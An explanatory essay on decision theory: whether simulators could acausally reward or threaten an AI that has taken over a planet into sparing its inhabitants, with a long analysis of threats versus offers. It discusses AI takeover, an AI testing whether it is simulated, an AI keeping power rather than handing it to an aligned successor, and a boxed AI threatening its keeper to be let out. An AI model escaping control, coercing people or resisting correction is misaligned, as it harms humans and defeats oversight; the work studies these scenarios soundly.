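# Can simulators blackmail a decision-theoretic AI with threats or rewards?

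## The parties, the decision theories and the origin of the question

Since the 2000s, philosophers and AI-safety researchers have argued over whether someone who runs simulated worlds could influence an AI outside those worlds without any contact with it. Suppose an AI has just seized control of an inhabited planet. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible (the field's stock example of a goal unrelated to human welfare), and the planet is useful raw material. Before it acts, it considers that an advanced civilisation may be running many simulations of this world, each containing a copy of the AI, and may give ten real planets to every copy that leaves the inhabitants alone. The AI cannot tell whether it is one of those copies. If it is, it gains ten planets by sparing this one, but if it isn't, it loses one planet and gets nothing in return.

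The figures come from David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi wants a future humanity to make this arrangement on behalf of worlds where an AI has escaped human control.

The civilisation in the story is the simulator. It wants AIs of a certain kind to perform a demanded act, here sparing the planet, in places it cannot reach. It can watch everything in its own simulated worlds and reward AIs there accordingly, but it never sees the target, the AI whose behaviour it is trying to change. The target has both simulated and unsimulated instances. They all have the same decision procedure, goals and evidence, so an argument that persuades one will persuade the rest. The civilisation can reward only the simulated instances, but only an unsimulated instance controls the planet it wants to save. No instance can see the simulators, so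 each has to work out from general considerations whether they exist, what they want and whether they would keep their word.

### Some terms

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. If the target thinks there are 99 simulated instances for every unsimulated one, and has no evidence about which kind it is, a natural credence that it is simulated is 0.99.

Expected utility is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by the credence in it. Suppose the AI counts value in real planets and has a credence of 0.5 that it is simulated. Sparing the planet is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and using it is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, since a planet inside a simulation is worth nothing to the AI. With a credence of 0.01, sparing the planet is worth 0.1 and using it is worth 0.99, so the AI uses it.

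A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it might meet, while an act is one choice in one situation. For example, "never pay a kidnapper" is a policy, and paying a particular ransom is an act. The difference matters when other people can foresee the policy, because kidnappers who expect no ransom have less reason to kidnap.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own policy. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium because a player always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

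Subgame perfection is a stricter test, which requires the policies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. In another story from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will crash the market, costing an AI trader and the researcher at least $150 million each, unless the trader wires over $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and can predict the trader perfectly. If the trader would refuse and the researcher therefore releases nothing, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by changing policy alone. These policies fail subgame perfection, because once the virus is out, the trader loses less by paying than by refusing. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the researcher releases the virus and the trader pays.

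That result is awkward for anyone who thinks the trader ought to refuse, and it depends on what the trader should count as the consequences of refusing. Expected utility alone does not settle this because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, calculating it requires a view of what would happen if an agent took an action that it will not actually take. Decision theories differ in how they determine this.

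### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes in front of an agent. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The agent chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes and left.

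Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, so its credence that the box is full is a fixed number, q, whichever act it considers. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both whatever q is. Agents who reason like this nearly always leave with $1,000, while one-boxers leave with $1,000,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has decided to enrich people who choose irrationally, and that this does not make their choice rational. Soares and Fallenstein, who reject CDT, acknowledge that it is the standard theory in academic philosophy.

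Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who learns that they have taken only the opaque box can expect $990,000, while someone who learns that they have taken both can expect $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box.

Logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes functional and updateless decision theory, also takes one box, but for a different reason. LDT treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure, and the predictor must have run or modelled that same procedure to predict the choice. The agent therefore chooses as if it were setting the output everywhere the procedure appears, including in the predictor's model. If the output is "one box", the predictor's model gives the same output and the predictor fills the box.

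EDT and LDT can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something that the decision procedure did not help produce. Soares and Fallenstein also construct a case of this kind. An AI investor has a credence of 0.4 per cent that a scandal will cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming, and who can predict the investor, sends a letter asking for $100 million in just two circumstances: there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will not. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT pays. But paying does not prevent scandals. A policy of paying only attracts letters, which will come in 99.6 per cent of cases. The payer expects to lose about $100.2 million and the refuser about $0.6 million. Both CDT and LDT refuse to pay.

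In the virus case, a CDT trader pays, because paying has better effects than refusing once the virus is out. The trader gives no weight to the fact that the researcher released the virus only because the trader was going to pay. An LDT trader takes this into account and refuses.

In the opening case, a target that follows CDT and has a credence of 0.5 that it is simulated will spare the planet without any of this machinery, because if it is simulated, sparing the planet causes the simulators to reward it. The choice of decision theory matters earlier, when the simulators decide whether to build the worlds at all based on what they expect the target to do.

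### Acausal trade

Two agents who cannot communicate may still be able to strike a bargain if each can work out how the other reasons. In this kind of bargain, called acausal trade, each does something the other values, on the understanding that the other, reasoning in the same way, will do likewise. The simplest instance is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, where the two choices must match and cooperation gets each player 2 instead of 1. If the other player makes the same choice only 90 per cent of the time, cooperating still gets 1.8 on average, against 1.2 for defecting. An agent following CDT defects in both versions because it treats the other player's choice as fixed. Matolcsi regards the planet scheme as a trade of this sort, between worlds where humanity builds an AI that shares its aims and worlds where an AI takes over. Humanity gives up ten planets where it wins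 and keeps one where it loses. Matolcsi concedes that a strict total utilitarian, who adds up welfare across all the worlds, would call that a poor bargain, but he thinks plenty of people would accept it to keep their friends and children alive. He finds it easier to think in terms of simulations, which also help with the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares's objection that the survivors would struggle to guess the goals of AIs in other worlds, and so what to offer them. Simulators can find out by examining their copy of the AI.

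### How the question arose

The philosopher Adam Elga had published a version with a human villain by 2004. In his paper "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief", Dr. Evil learns that an exact duplicate of him faces torture unless the duplicate gives up his plans. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), an entry on a blog about deterring AIs by similar means, noted that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

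The AI version dates from 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that people publicly promise to have a future friendly AI run copies of any hypothetical rogue AI. The friendly AI would switch off the copies that tried to destroy humanity and let those that held back finish the calculation they cared about. Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be simulated tries to behave as its simulators would want.

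In 2016 Paul Christiano shifted attention from how an AI bargains to how it predicts. He argued that the universal prior, a formal way of setting initial credences that favours simple hypotheses, would give weight to simulated worlds whose makers had an interest in misleading anyone who relied on the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later made the case at length, and *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes how one sceptic was partly persuaded. Also around 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists blackmail and the coercion of an AI's beliefs about its surroundings as separate dangers, and advises designers to keep a first advanced AI from thinking about aliens at all.

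Soares then argued in a 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, that no clever simulation argument would bring a superintelligence under control. Matolcsi replied in 2024 with a proposal to ask for one planet in exchange for resources from a civilisation that has already succeeded. Soares and Yudkowsky remain unpersuaded. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contends that an AI would have no particular reason to expect its imagined simulators to favour AIs that treat humans well.

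### Threats and rewards

Much of this history concerns threats of punishment, and LDT's known answer to these is to refuse. The researcher with the virus targets only traders who will pay, so a trader whose policy is to refuse never receives the demand and keeps its money. According to Matolcsi, Soares similarly thinks that a smart AI would refuse to give in to simulators who threaten torture, and that the threat would achieve nothing. Matolcsi grants that Soares may be right but still objects to such threats on moral grounds.

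A policy of refusing threats benefits an AI by making threats pointless, but it is not obvious what the AI would gain by refusing a reward such as ten planets. Simulators who foresee the refusal will not spend the resources, and the AI ends up with what it would have had if nobody had thought of simulating it. It avoids no loss and gives up a gain that may be large by its own goals. Matolcsi says his proposal is not a threat, because a simulated AI that refuses can still have a server to run on, and because an AI with almost any goal would probably be glad that simulators had made the copies. The idea that an AI might turn down rewards is nearly as old as the original simulation proposal. In December 2007, the blog that carried *Adam Elga on deterrence* listed ways in which deterrence could fail. One was an AI whose goals forbade it to let anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment, even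 where giving way would serve all its other goals. The blog gave no reason why an AI would have such a goal.

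## How simulators build worlds that give an AI a reason to comply

Simulators who want to protect a planet they cannot reach first choose which AI to copy and at what stage of its development. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi picks an AI that has just become able to take over its world but has not had time to build far more intelligent successors. A weaker AI would not be able to decide the planet's fate, and a much stronger one might realize it is in a simulation. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) uses the term "Young AI" for an AI at this stage, which has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers it the most dangerous type because it understands little and faces pressure from competitors.

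In Matolcsi's plan, the simulators are a future humanity that has made a superintelligence with human aims and spread across much of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, and let each simulation run until an AI takes over. Matolcsi expects ordinary computer simulations to be convincing enough. If they aren't, the simulators could set aside real planets, let life evolve and build AI there, watch everything with tiny robots, and surround each planet with false stars.

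If the builders refuse to simulate something, an AI that observes it can infer that its world is not a simulation. Matolcsi would prefer the humans in these worlds to be actors from outside the simulation, or figures with no inner experience, so that nobody suffers. He can't extend this to the AI, because if the builders never simulated a conscious AI, a conscious AI that had taken over an unsimulated world would know that nobody was going to reward it.

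The simulators demand that the AI make sure no other dangerous AI appears, without otherwise harming people. It must then rewrite its own code so that it never harms them and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It has to do this before it becomes much smarter or better informed, but afterwards it is free to conquer the rest of the universe.

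The builders watch, and their superintelligent advisers check that the commitment binds the AI and its successors. If it does, the builders reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in their own universe, which it can use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. If the AI starts harming people, or looks for signs of a simulation before it has made the commitment, they stop it, and the best it can then expect is a server to run on.

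Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving everybody alone. He would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking over, but would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some humans alive and free. He would also give two if the AI killed everyone but kept their uploaded minds running, provided that those minds had experiences like the originals'. The AI could earn another ten by improving Earth. Since rewarding AIs that behave well after taking over might encourage takeovers, he adds a rule for a capable AI that chooses not to scheme and lets its training change its goals. The builders would save a copy from before the change, revive it later and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to a successor with human aims.

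### Influence without a message

The builders send nothing to the planet they want to save and rely on the AI there to consider who would simulate an AI in exactly its position. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a species like humanity would be obvious candidates, with at least as much reason to revisit this moment as the descendants of a victorious AI.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) describes the general mechanism. Powerful beings control some places that distant actors care about, and they can make what happens there depend on their models of how those actors behave. Once the actors take this into account, the beings have some influence over regions they do not control. In Matolcsi's scheme, the simulated AI is the model, and the ten planets are what the distant AI cares about.

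Human writing can still help. Matolcsi says he published his proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that civilisations unsure of their own success make plans of this kind. Turchin addresses his article to future AIs, assuming that an AI interested in improving itself will read what people have written about AI before it reads about other subjects. Both texts are examples of how such civilisations think, not messages from simulators, since neither author knows whether anyone will ever be able to run the simulations. The simulated worlds can contain the same texts, so the AI can't tell from reading them whether its world is simulated.

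### How likely must a paying simulator be?

Let p be the target's credence that it is in a simulation whose makers will pay for compliance. Let R be the reward, and let C be what the target gives up by complying if it is unsimulated. Complying is worth R with credence p, and refusing is worth C with credence 1 − p. The target should therefore comply if

pR > (1 − p)C.

Equivalently, p must exceed C/(R + C). With R = 10 planets and C = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. At a credence of 0.08, sparing the planet is worth 0.8 and using it is worth 0.92, so the AI uses it. At 0.10, the values are 1.0 and 0.9, so the AI spares it.

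The condition can also be written as p/(1 − p) > C/R. The odds of a simulation that rewards compliance must then be better than one to ten, and doubling those odds helps the simulators exactly as much as doubling the reward. Matolcsi treats the ten planets and the number of simulations as placeholders. A successful civilisation would set them after estimating how likely its success had been, and would run more simulations if the chance had been low. This assumes that running more simulations raises the target's credence that it is in one. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2024) rejects the common belief that discovering many simulations must have that effect.

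Not all simulators reward compliance, so p is smaller than the credence that the world is a simulation. Suppose the target has a credence of 0.5 that it is unsimulated, 0.1 that its simulators will reward it for complying, and 0.4 that its simulators are indifferent to its choice. Sparing the planet is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Using it is worth only 0.5, because a simulated planet is worth nothing to this AI. The formula above gives 0.9 for using the planet because it treats the case of indifferent simulators as unsimulated, so it overstates what the AI gives up by complying.

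The threshold also depends on the AI's goal. A paperclip maximiser minds losing any planet, but an AI with one large, finite task might hardly mind. If that loss, C, is a hundredth as large, the threshold for a ten-planet reward drops to about 0.1 per cent. Giving a consolation to AIs that refuse raises the threshold, because compliance then gains the AI only the difference between the reward and the consolation. A server is a consolation worth almost nothing to a paperclip maximiser, but it may be worth nearly as much as the reward to an AI that wants only to survive. For AIs like that, Matolcsi replaces the planets with graded chances of survival.

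In the threat version, the simulators punish refusal instead of rewarding compliance. If L is the loss that a simulated target avoids by complying, the condition becomes pL > (1 − p)C. A threatened loss worth ten planets gives the same threshold of 1/11, and a CDT target that believes the threat has as much reason to comply as one that believes in the reward. However, the simulators have to deliver a reward whenever the target complies, but a punishment only when it refuses, so if every copy gave in, the threat would take no resources beyond those needed to run the worlds.

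### Why the commitment comes before the test

Suppose the builders let the AI check whether it was in a simulation and still rewarded it for complying afterwards. If it could find out for certain, it would comply and collect the reward in a simulation but use the planet in an unsimulated world, so no unsimulated planet would survive. That plan is worth pR + (1 − p)C, which is always more than the pR it gets by complying without checking. With p = 0.5 and the usual figures, the AI would expect 5.5 planets instead of 5.

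The builders therefore treat an AI's attempt to find out whether it is simulated as a refusal. An AI that investigates first now gets nothing if it is simulated and keeps its planet if it isn't. Its expected value is 0.5, no better than if it had used the planet straight away.

The right order is not enough by itself, because an AI that only decided to spare people could change its mind. Matolcsi expects the AI to become more confident that it is unsimulated as it spreads through space, since simulators would be unlikely to build worlds that large. Once p fell below 1/11, it would want the planet back. If it had already rewritten its code to commit itself to sparing people, it would keep that commitment even after it no longer had a reason to make it.

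A young AI may find it hard to rewrite its own goals reliably, since it would basically have to solve the problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. He points out that the AI would be wise to solve this problem anyway before building successors smarter than itself.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Nelson's 2007 proposal has the same structure. His simulators are people who survive to 2050 with a friendly AI's help, and their target is an AI let loose in 2040 that wants only to finish a long calculation. Nelson asks more of the AI than Matolcsi, who wants it only to leave people alone. It must rewrite itself to become friendly, and a copy that complies gets a smaller reward, which is only the chance to finish its calculation.

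Turchin quotes a second promise from Nelson, which had no fixed terms. If things went well, Nelson would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best on a rogue AI if he had made it in 2007, and would then act as though he had made it. A rogue AI that could work out the answer would have a reason to comply with terms that nobody had written down.

A version called the Open Promise appeared in November 2007 on the blog that later carried *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). Under it, people would give up no more than about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's future resources and would not have to do anything they found blatantly unethical. An equally small benefit would be enough, such as cutting the risk of humanity's destruction from 50 per cent to just under 49.9995 per cent.

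Turchin thinks the weak point of Nelson's plan is that the rogue AI may not believe it. It may doubt that anyone will ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to one, or that a friendly AI could model it. Each doubt lowers p. Matolcsi's version depends less on any one person keeping a promise, because the target only has to believe that some successful civilisation would act on similar principles. Turchin's own revision doesn't require humans to build a friendly AI. He also asks the rogue AI for full benevolence instead of just restraint, which would take about a millionth of its resources. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, he estimates this as the energy of 100,000 stars.

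Bostrom's anthropic capture is the least specific version. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, lists it among methods for limiting what an AI can do, along with boxing (cutting the AI off from the outside world) and tripwires that shut the AI down if it crosses a boundary. The summary doesn't specify a simulator, demand or reward, so the AI has to guess all three.

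The blogger Scott Alexander uses the name "simulation capture" for an idea he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the AI is the simulator and a human is the target. An AI confined to a computer tells its keeper that it is running a million conscious copies of him, all hearing the same message, and that it will torture the copies unless he lets it out. If the keeper believes this and counts himself as equally likely to be any of the million and one, the odds that he is a copy are a million to one. By the threat condition, he should release the AI unless doing so would be more than a million times as bad as the torture, which it could well be if the AI might go on to kill everyone. The keeper may also doubt that the AI is telling the truth. Matolcsi's builders avoid this problem because they tell their target nothing until the simulation is over.

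Alexander mentions a stranger reading, in which two identical minds share a single consciousness and making the copies moves most of the keeper into the simulation. He also imagines, half in jest, a coalition of superintelligences that uses the technique to reward people in universes it can't reach for behaving morally. When these people die, the coalition continues their lives in a simulation.

### What breaks the construction

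The simulated worlds do not all have to be perfect. Suppose a target starts with even odds between an unsimulated world and a simulation that rewards compliance, and thinks it would have noticed a flaw in 80 per cent of such simulations. If it finds no flaw, the odds that it is in one fall to one to five, or a probability of about 17 per cent. A reward of ten planets is still enough to make it comply. If it would have noticed a flaw in 90 per cent of the simulations, the odds fall to one to ten and the incentive disappears. The scheme would fail if every simulation shared a flaw that every target could find.

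Matolcsi considers this kind of failure very unlikely, because the builders can interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thinking, and the AI can't know what computers, or what physics, exist outside its world. But he would refuse on moral grounds to simulate an AI whose life was constant misery and which would never be glad to have existed. An AI in that condition could therefore conclude that it was not in a simulation and that it could safely kill everyone. Matolcsi would rather accept that risk than create such lives.

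*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* lists several reasons why the simulations might never exist. They might need too many resources, break a future society's rules about creating minds, or risk letting the copied AI escape. After succeeding, people might also fail to honour what they had endorsed earlier, or fulfil a vague promise in some low-effort, useless way. A target that expects any of this will have a low p, however good the simulations would have been.

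An AI that complies can lose far more than one planet if complying delays its expansion into space. Its fastest route might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would probably make the planet uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. If sparing humanity delays the AI by a year, C is three galaxies, and an offer of ten planets is trivial.

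However, the same loss is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi thinks rival alien civilisations could raise it to at most one part in a hundred million. He proposes that the simulators find out how much their copy expects to lose and promise considerably more. He also suspects that a sensible AI would think for a long time before launching probes it might lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars. The deterrence blog's 2012 list gives a less optimistic view of an AI that values every share of the cosmos equally. If even a tiny change to its plans carries a substantial minimum loss or risk, the simulators may be unable to offer enough.

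A reward for sparing people may do little to make the takeover itself peaceful. If an unsimulated AI is competing with humans or other AIs for control, it stands to gain the universe, so losing a few planets as a penalty for casualties would matter little to it. Matolcsi concedes that an AI persuaded by his argument might still use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances of winning.

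The AI may also fail to comply if it cannot work out what its simulators want. If it thinks simulators who would reward it for destroying humanity are as likely and as generous as those who would reward it for sparing humanity, the two rewards cancel out. Sparing humanity would then only lose it the planet in the unsimulated case, so it uses the planet. If it has no idea what any simulator wants, it may ignore them all. Matolcsi admits this is possible but doubts that many other potential simulators are as likely as a successful humanity. He also thinks the AI could predict the simulators' demand well enough, because training will have made it good at predicting which actions earn a reward, and leaving people alive is a much simpler request than giving them the best possible future.

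Some AIs might never reason this way. The deterrence blog's 2007 list includes an AI that destroys the world before considering simulations, and one whose makers are certain their world is real and have programmed it to assume the same. Matolcsi imagines an AI that laughs at giving up a tangible planet for simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI couldn't manage a takeover, but notes that some people who are shrewd in practical politics would never take a simulation argument seriously.

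An AI might also plan simulations of its own. It could plan to conquer the universe, then run many copies of its early life and give every copy the survival or success it wanted. At the moment of takeover, an AI might then think it was more likely to be one of those copies than to be in a simulation built by humans. Matolcsi raises this possibility for AIs that care mainly about survival or a limited task, and says he does not know how to reason about it. Such an AI might decide on these grounds to keep power instead of handing it to a successor with human aims. He thinks the AI would still have a reason to leave people alive, because sparing them would take very few of its resources and would improve its chances if its simulators turned out to be human.

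## What separates a threat from an offer

An AI that refuses threats must be able to recognise them. It can't refuse every conditional proposal, because trade depends on them. Suppose a dealer wants $5,000 for a car, and a man with a bomb wants $5,000 not to blow up a car that the target already owns. In either case, the target will have a car if it pays, and $5,000 but no car if it refuses. The options are identical, so the target can't use them to tell which proposal to refuse. The difference lies in the baseline, which is what the target would have had if nobody had tried to influence it. That is $5,000 and no car in the dealer's case, but both the money and the car in the bomber's.

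Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) began a long argument about this distinction on the forum LessWrong. Nesov used "blackmail" for extortion of any kind, not just threats to reveal a secret. Under the definition he examined, a blackmailer leaves the target with two options, both worse for the target than the baseline and one of them better for the blackmailer. If the baseline is worse for the target than the options, the parties are bargaining. He pointed out that without a baseline, not blowing up someone's car would look like a charitable gift.

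### Candidate tests

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example that almost anyone would call a threat. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care equally about every dollar. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that wipes out Bob's money, and she says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. Bob will have $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses and she presses the button, both worse than his baseline of $10,000. Alice would have no reason to press the button if she weren't trying to influence him, and pressing it costs her money. Each of these features could serve as a test for threats, but each gives odd results in other cases.

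By the baseline test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the target worse off than the baseline. But people disagree about baselines. Suppose a child is drowning, and a passer-by will save the child only if you pay him $1,000. If the baseline is that he does nothing, the child drowns, and his proposal is an offer. If the baseline is that he does what he ought to do, he saves the child for free, and his proposal is a threat. One of Nesov's commenters preferred the moral baseline and applied it to selling food to a family so poor that one ought to give it to them. Another pointed out that when firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of blackmail. They probably disagree about what each owes the other.

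Another commenter suggested a baseline that requires no moral judgement, which is what the other party would do if they thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. If a passer-by would still rescue the child in that case, his demand for money is a threat, but if he would let the child drown, it is an offer, however repellent. The commenter noticed that this gives people a reason to make themselves callous, so that their threats will pass for offers. But anyone who does this is expecting the target to respond, so the target can use their earlier character as the baseline.

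The motive test asks whether the other party would still carry out the harmful act if it could not influence the target. Suppose a lender tells a borrower to pay the mortgage or lose the house. The lender is only announcing what it will do in its own interest, though this can sound like a threat because the borrower would like to keep both the house and the money. The lender would repossess the house even from someone it knew would never pay, because selling the house recovers the loan. A borrower who refuses to pay on principle will lose the house, and the refusal won't discourage lenders from repossessing other houses.

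The motive test departs from ordinary usage when a bomber enjoys blowing up cars. He demands $10,000 to leave a car alone, but would blow it up for fun if nobody could pay him. The commenter who raised this case thought it was obviously blackmail. By the motive test it isn't, because he would have blown up the car anyway and the owner is paying him not to. That answer makes sense for an agent deciding which proposals to refuse, because refusing won't save the car and a reputation for refusing won't keep this bomber away.

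Criminal law poses the opposite problem. Prisons are expensive, and a state that imprisons people purely to deter crime would not do so if punishment influenced nobody. Its laws are therefore threats by the motive test, and someone who refused to give in to any threat would ignore them. One of Nesov's commenters exempted certain organisations from the rule against giving in, but found the exemption ugly and wasn't sure which organisations to exempt. Another replied that punishment is retaliation, whereas blackmail involves unprovoked harm. This distinction again makes the answer depend on what people owe one another, though it may be how most people see it.

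By the cost test, a proposal is a threat only if carrying out the harm costs the threatener something. This usually gives the same answer as the motive test, since people rarely accept a loss to do harm without some purpose. But if Alice's button is free, her proposal is a threat by the motive test and not by the cost test, because she would press the button only to get Bob's money but would lose nothing by pressing it. The cost matters because it determines how well refusal protects the target. If Alice commits to pressing the $500 button whenever Bob refuses, her threat is worth making only if the chance that he will pay is greater than one in three, whereas with a free button any chance is enough.

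Harm to the threatener can't be the only criterion, however. Suppose a monopolist announces that he won't sell unless he gets 99 per cent of the profit from the deal. Walking away would lose him a profitable sale, and he would do it only to influence the buyer. But a buyer who refuses is no worse off than if the monopolist had never made the proposal, so this is hard bargaining rather than a threat. For the purposes of a policy of refusal, carrying out a threat has to leave the target below the baseline and also harm the threatener.

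### Does the category add anything?

One of Nesov's commenters put the difference more simply, saying that a target wants traders to choose it and threateners to choose someone else. If everyone knew that Bob would never pay, Alice would have no reason to threaten him, because carrying out the threat would cost her $500. If everyone knew that he would never buy a car, no dealer would approach him, and he would go without a car he might have wanted. So a target can ask whether it would be better off if others knew that it always refused such proposals.

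Nesov doubted that any such category could help with the decision. Once the target has received the threat, the baseline is no longer available. He asked why the target should give more attention to that lost possibility than to the possibility that the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a mock deity, will give it $1,000. A commenter answered that a known policy of refusing could have prevented the threat, while no policy could have created the monster. Nesov agreed that people make this distinction easily, but he wanted to know what formal rule they were following.

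His hypothesis was that "blackmail" is what it feels like when the mind has already worked out, by methods we don't understand, that cooperating would be a mistake. If so, the advice not to give in to blackmail leaves out the difficult part, which is deciding which cases count as blackmail. The question about being known to refuse seems to support this. To answer it, the target has to compare how it would do under a policy of refusing and a policy of complying, and it can then choose the better policy without calling anything a threat.

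I think Nesov's doubt is justified for an agent that can make the full comparison, but the category may still be useful to one that can't. Bob might have no idea how well Alice can predict him, yet still see that pressing the button would cost her money and gain her nothing.

### Four ways to treat a copy

Simulators might, for example, torture a copy that refuses, where "torture" means whatever the AI most wants to avoid. A paperclip maximiser might not mind pain, but it would mind someone destroying real paperclips. Torturing the copy uses up resources and gains the simulators nothing except influence, so it is a threat by both the motive test and the cost test.

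The simulators might instead reward a copy that complies and leave any other copy alone. This is not a threat by either test, because they lose nothing by withholding the reward and wouldn't have given away planets if they had no use for the AI's compliance.

The simulators might shut down a copy of the AI that refuses. This looks more like repossessing a house, because it saves the resources needed to run the copy and they might have stopped running it anyway. But if they believe they owe the AI a continued existence, shutting it down is bad by their own standards, and they may be doing it only to influence the AI. Matolcsi thinks there may be ethical reasons not to shut down an AI that refuses, but that its makers may not always be obliged to let it live for ever.

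The last possibility is Matolcsi's graded scheme for an AI with limited goals, such as surviving, protecting its reward signal or finishing one large task. If a simulated AI hands power to a successor that shares human aims, the simulators guarantee the AI's survival or the completion of its task. The successor may have a built-in rule to protect the old AI and leave it enough room for its goal. If the AI only commits to leaving people safe and free, the simulators shut it down with 50 per cent probability. If it does neither and harms people unnecessarily, they give it at most a 25 per cent chance of survival.

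### The baseline for a copy

The baseline test is much harder to apply to these cases than to Alice and Bob. Bob had his $10,000 before Alice came along, but a simulated copy exists only because the simulators want to influence AIs like it. At least three situations could serve as the copy's baseline.

One candidate baseline is that the copy never exists, since the simulators would not have made it if they had not tried to influence anyone. Another is that the copy exists and its simulation runs without interference. The third is what the AI could have expected if nobody had made any copies. It would then certainly be unsimulated and free to use its planet and whatever else it could reach.

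The table shows the result of each of the four treatments for an AI that cares about what happens to whichever instance it turns out to be.

| Treatment | Copy never exists | Simulation runs undisturbed | Nobody makes copies, so the AI is unsimulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture for refusal | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Payment for compliance, nothing otherwise | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| Shutdown for refusal | Offer | Threat | Threat |
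| Graded chances of survival | Offer | Threat | Threat |

Only torture is a threat on every baseline, while shutdown is a threat on some and not on others. Compared with never existing, a copy that refuses has had some time alive and lost nothing, provided its life was not worse than nothing, so letting a compliant copy continue is an offer. Compared with an undisturbed simulation that would have kept running, a copy that refuses loses its future, so shutdown is a threat. If the simulators would have ended the simulation on the day of the takeover anyway, a copy that refuses loses nothing, and letting a compliant copy continue is an offer.

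In the graded scheme, any chance of survival is an improvement on never existing. But suppose the AI would have been sure to survive if nobody had copied it, and now has a credence of 0.8 that it is simulated. If it is unsimulated, it will survive whatever it does. Its overall chance of survival is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 if it harms people, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if it leaves them alone. Handing over power brings the chance back to 1, assuming that the successor protects it in the unsimulated case too. So even complete compliance only restores the security it would have had without the simulators.

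A baseline of never existing counts far too many threats as offers, even though it is the most literal reading of "what would have happened otherwise". By that standard, a parent who threatened to kill a grown child unless the child paid would be making an offer, as long as the child's life had been worth living up to then. An undisturbed simulation is a better baseline for judging how the simulators treat a copy they have already made. But the target doesn't know whether it is a copy, and its policy will also govern its unsimulated instances. For a target choosing a policy, the relevant baseline therefore seems to be the third one, a world in which the simulators don't run their scheme, which is also the least favourable to them.

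### Is Matolcsi's proposal a threat?

Matolcsi wants the AI to benefit from having been brought to life, whatever it chooses. His reasons are partly moral, but he also wants to keep the proposal from counting as a threat in decision theory. He therefore includes a server for copies that refuse. The same worry is a secondary reason he refuses to simulate a constantly miserable AI, which might regard the creation of miserable copies as a threat and not give in.

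His argument works best if never existing is the baseline. It also works on the third baseline for a paperclip maximiser that counts real planets wherever they are. Suppose there is one unsimulated instance and one copy. If both refuse, the AI has as many planets as it would have had without the scheme. If both comply, it loses one planet and gains ten. The copy's existence doesn't harm this kind of AI, and the AI should want the simulators to choose it, so the proposal is an offer.

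Nate Soares, commenting on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, considered an AI that cares about its own experiences, weighted by how many instances have them. He argued that the proposal is technically a threat to that AI, because the simulators would have no reason to make it to an AI that was going to refuse, and the AI would have better prospects if they never made it.

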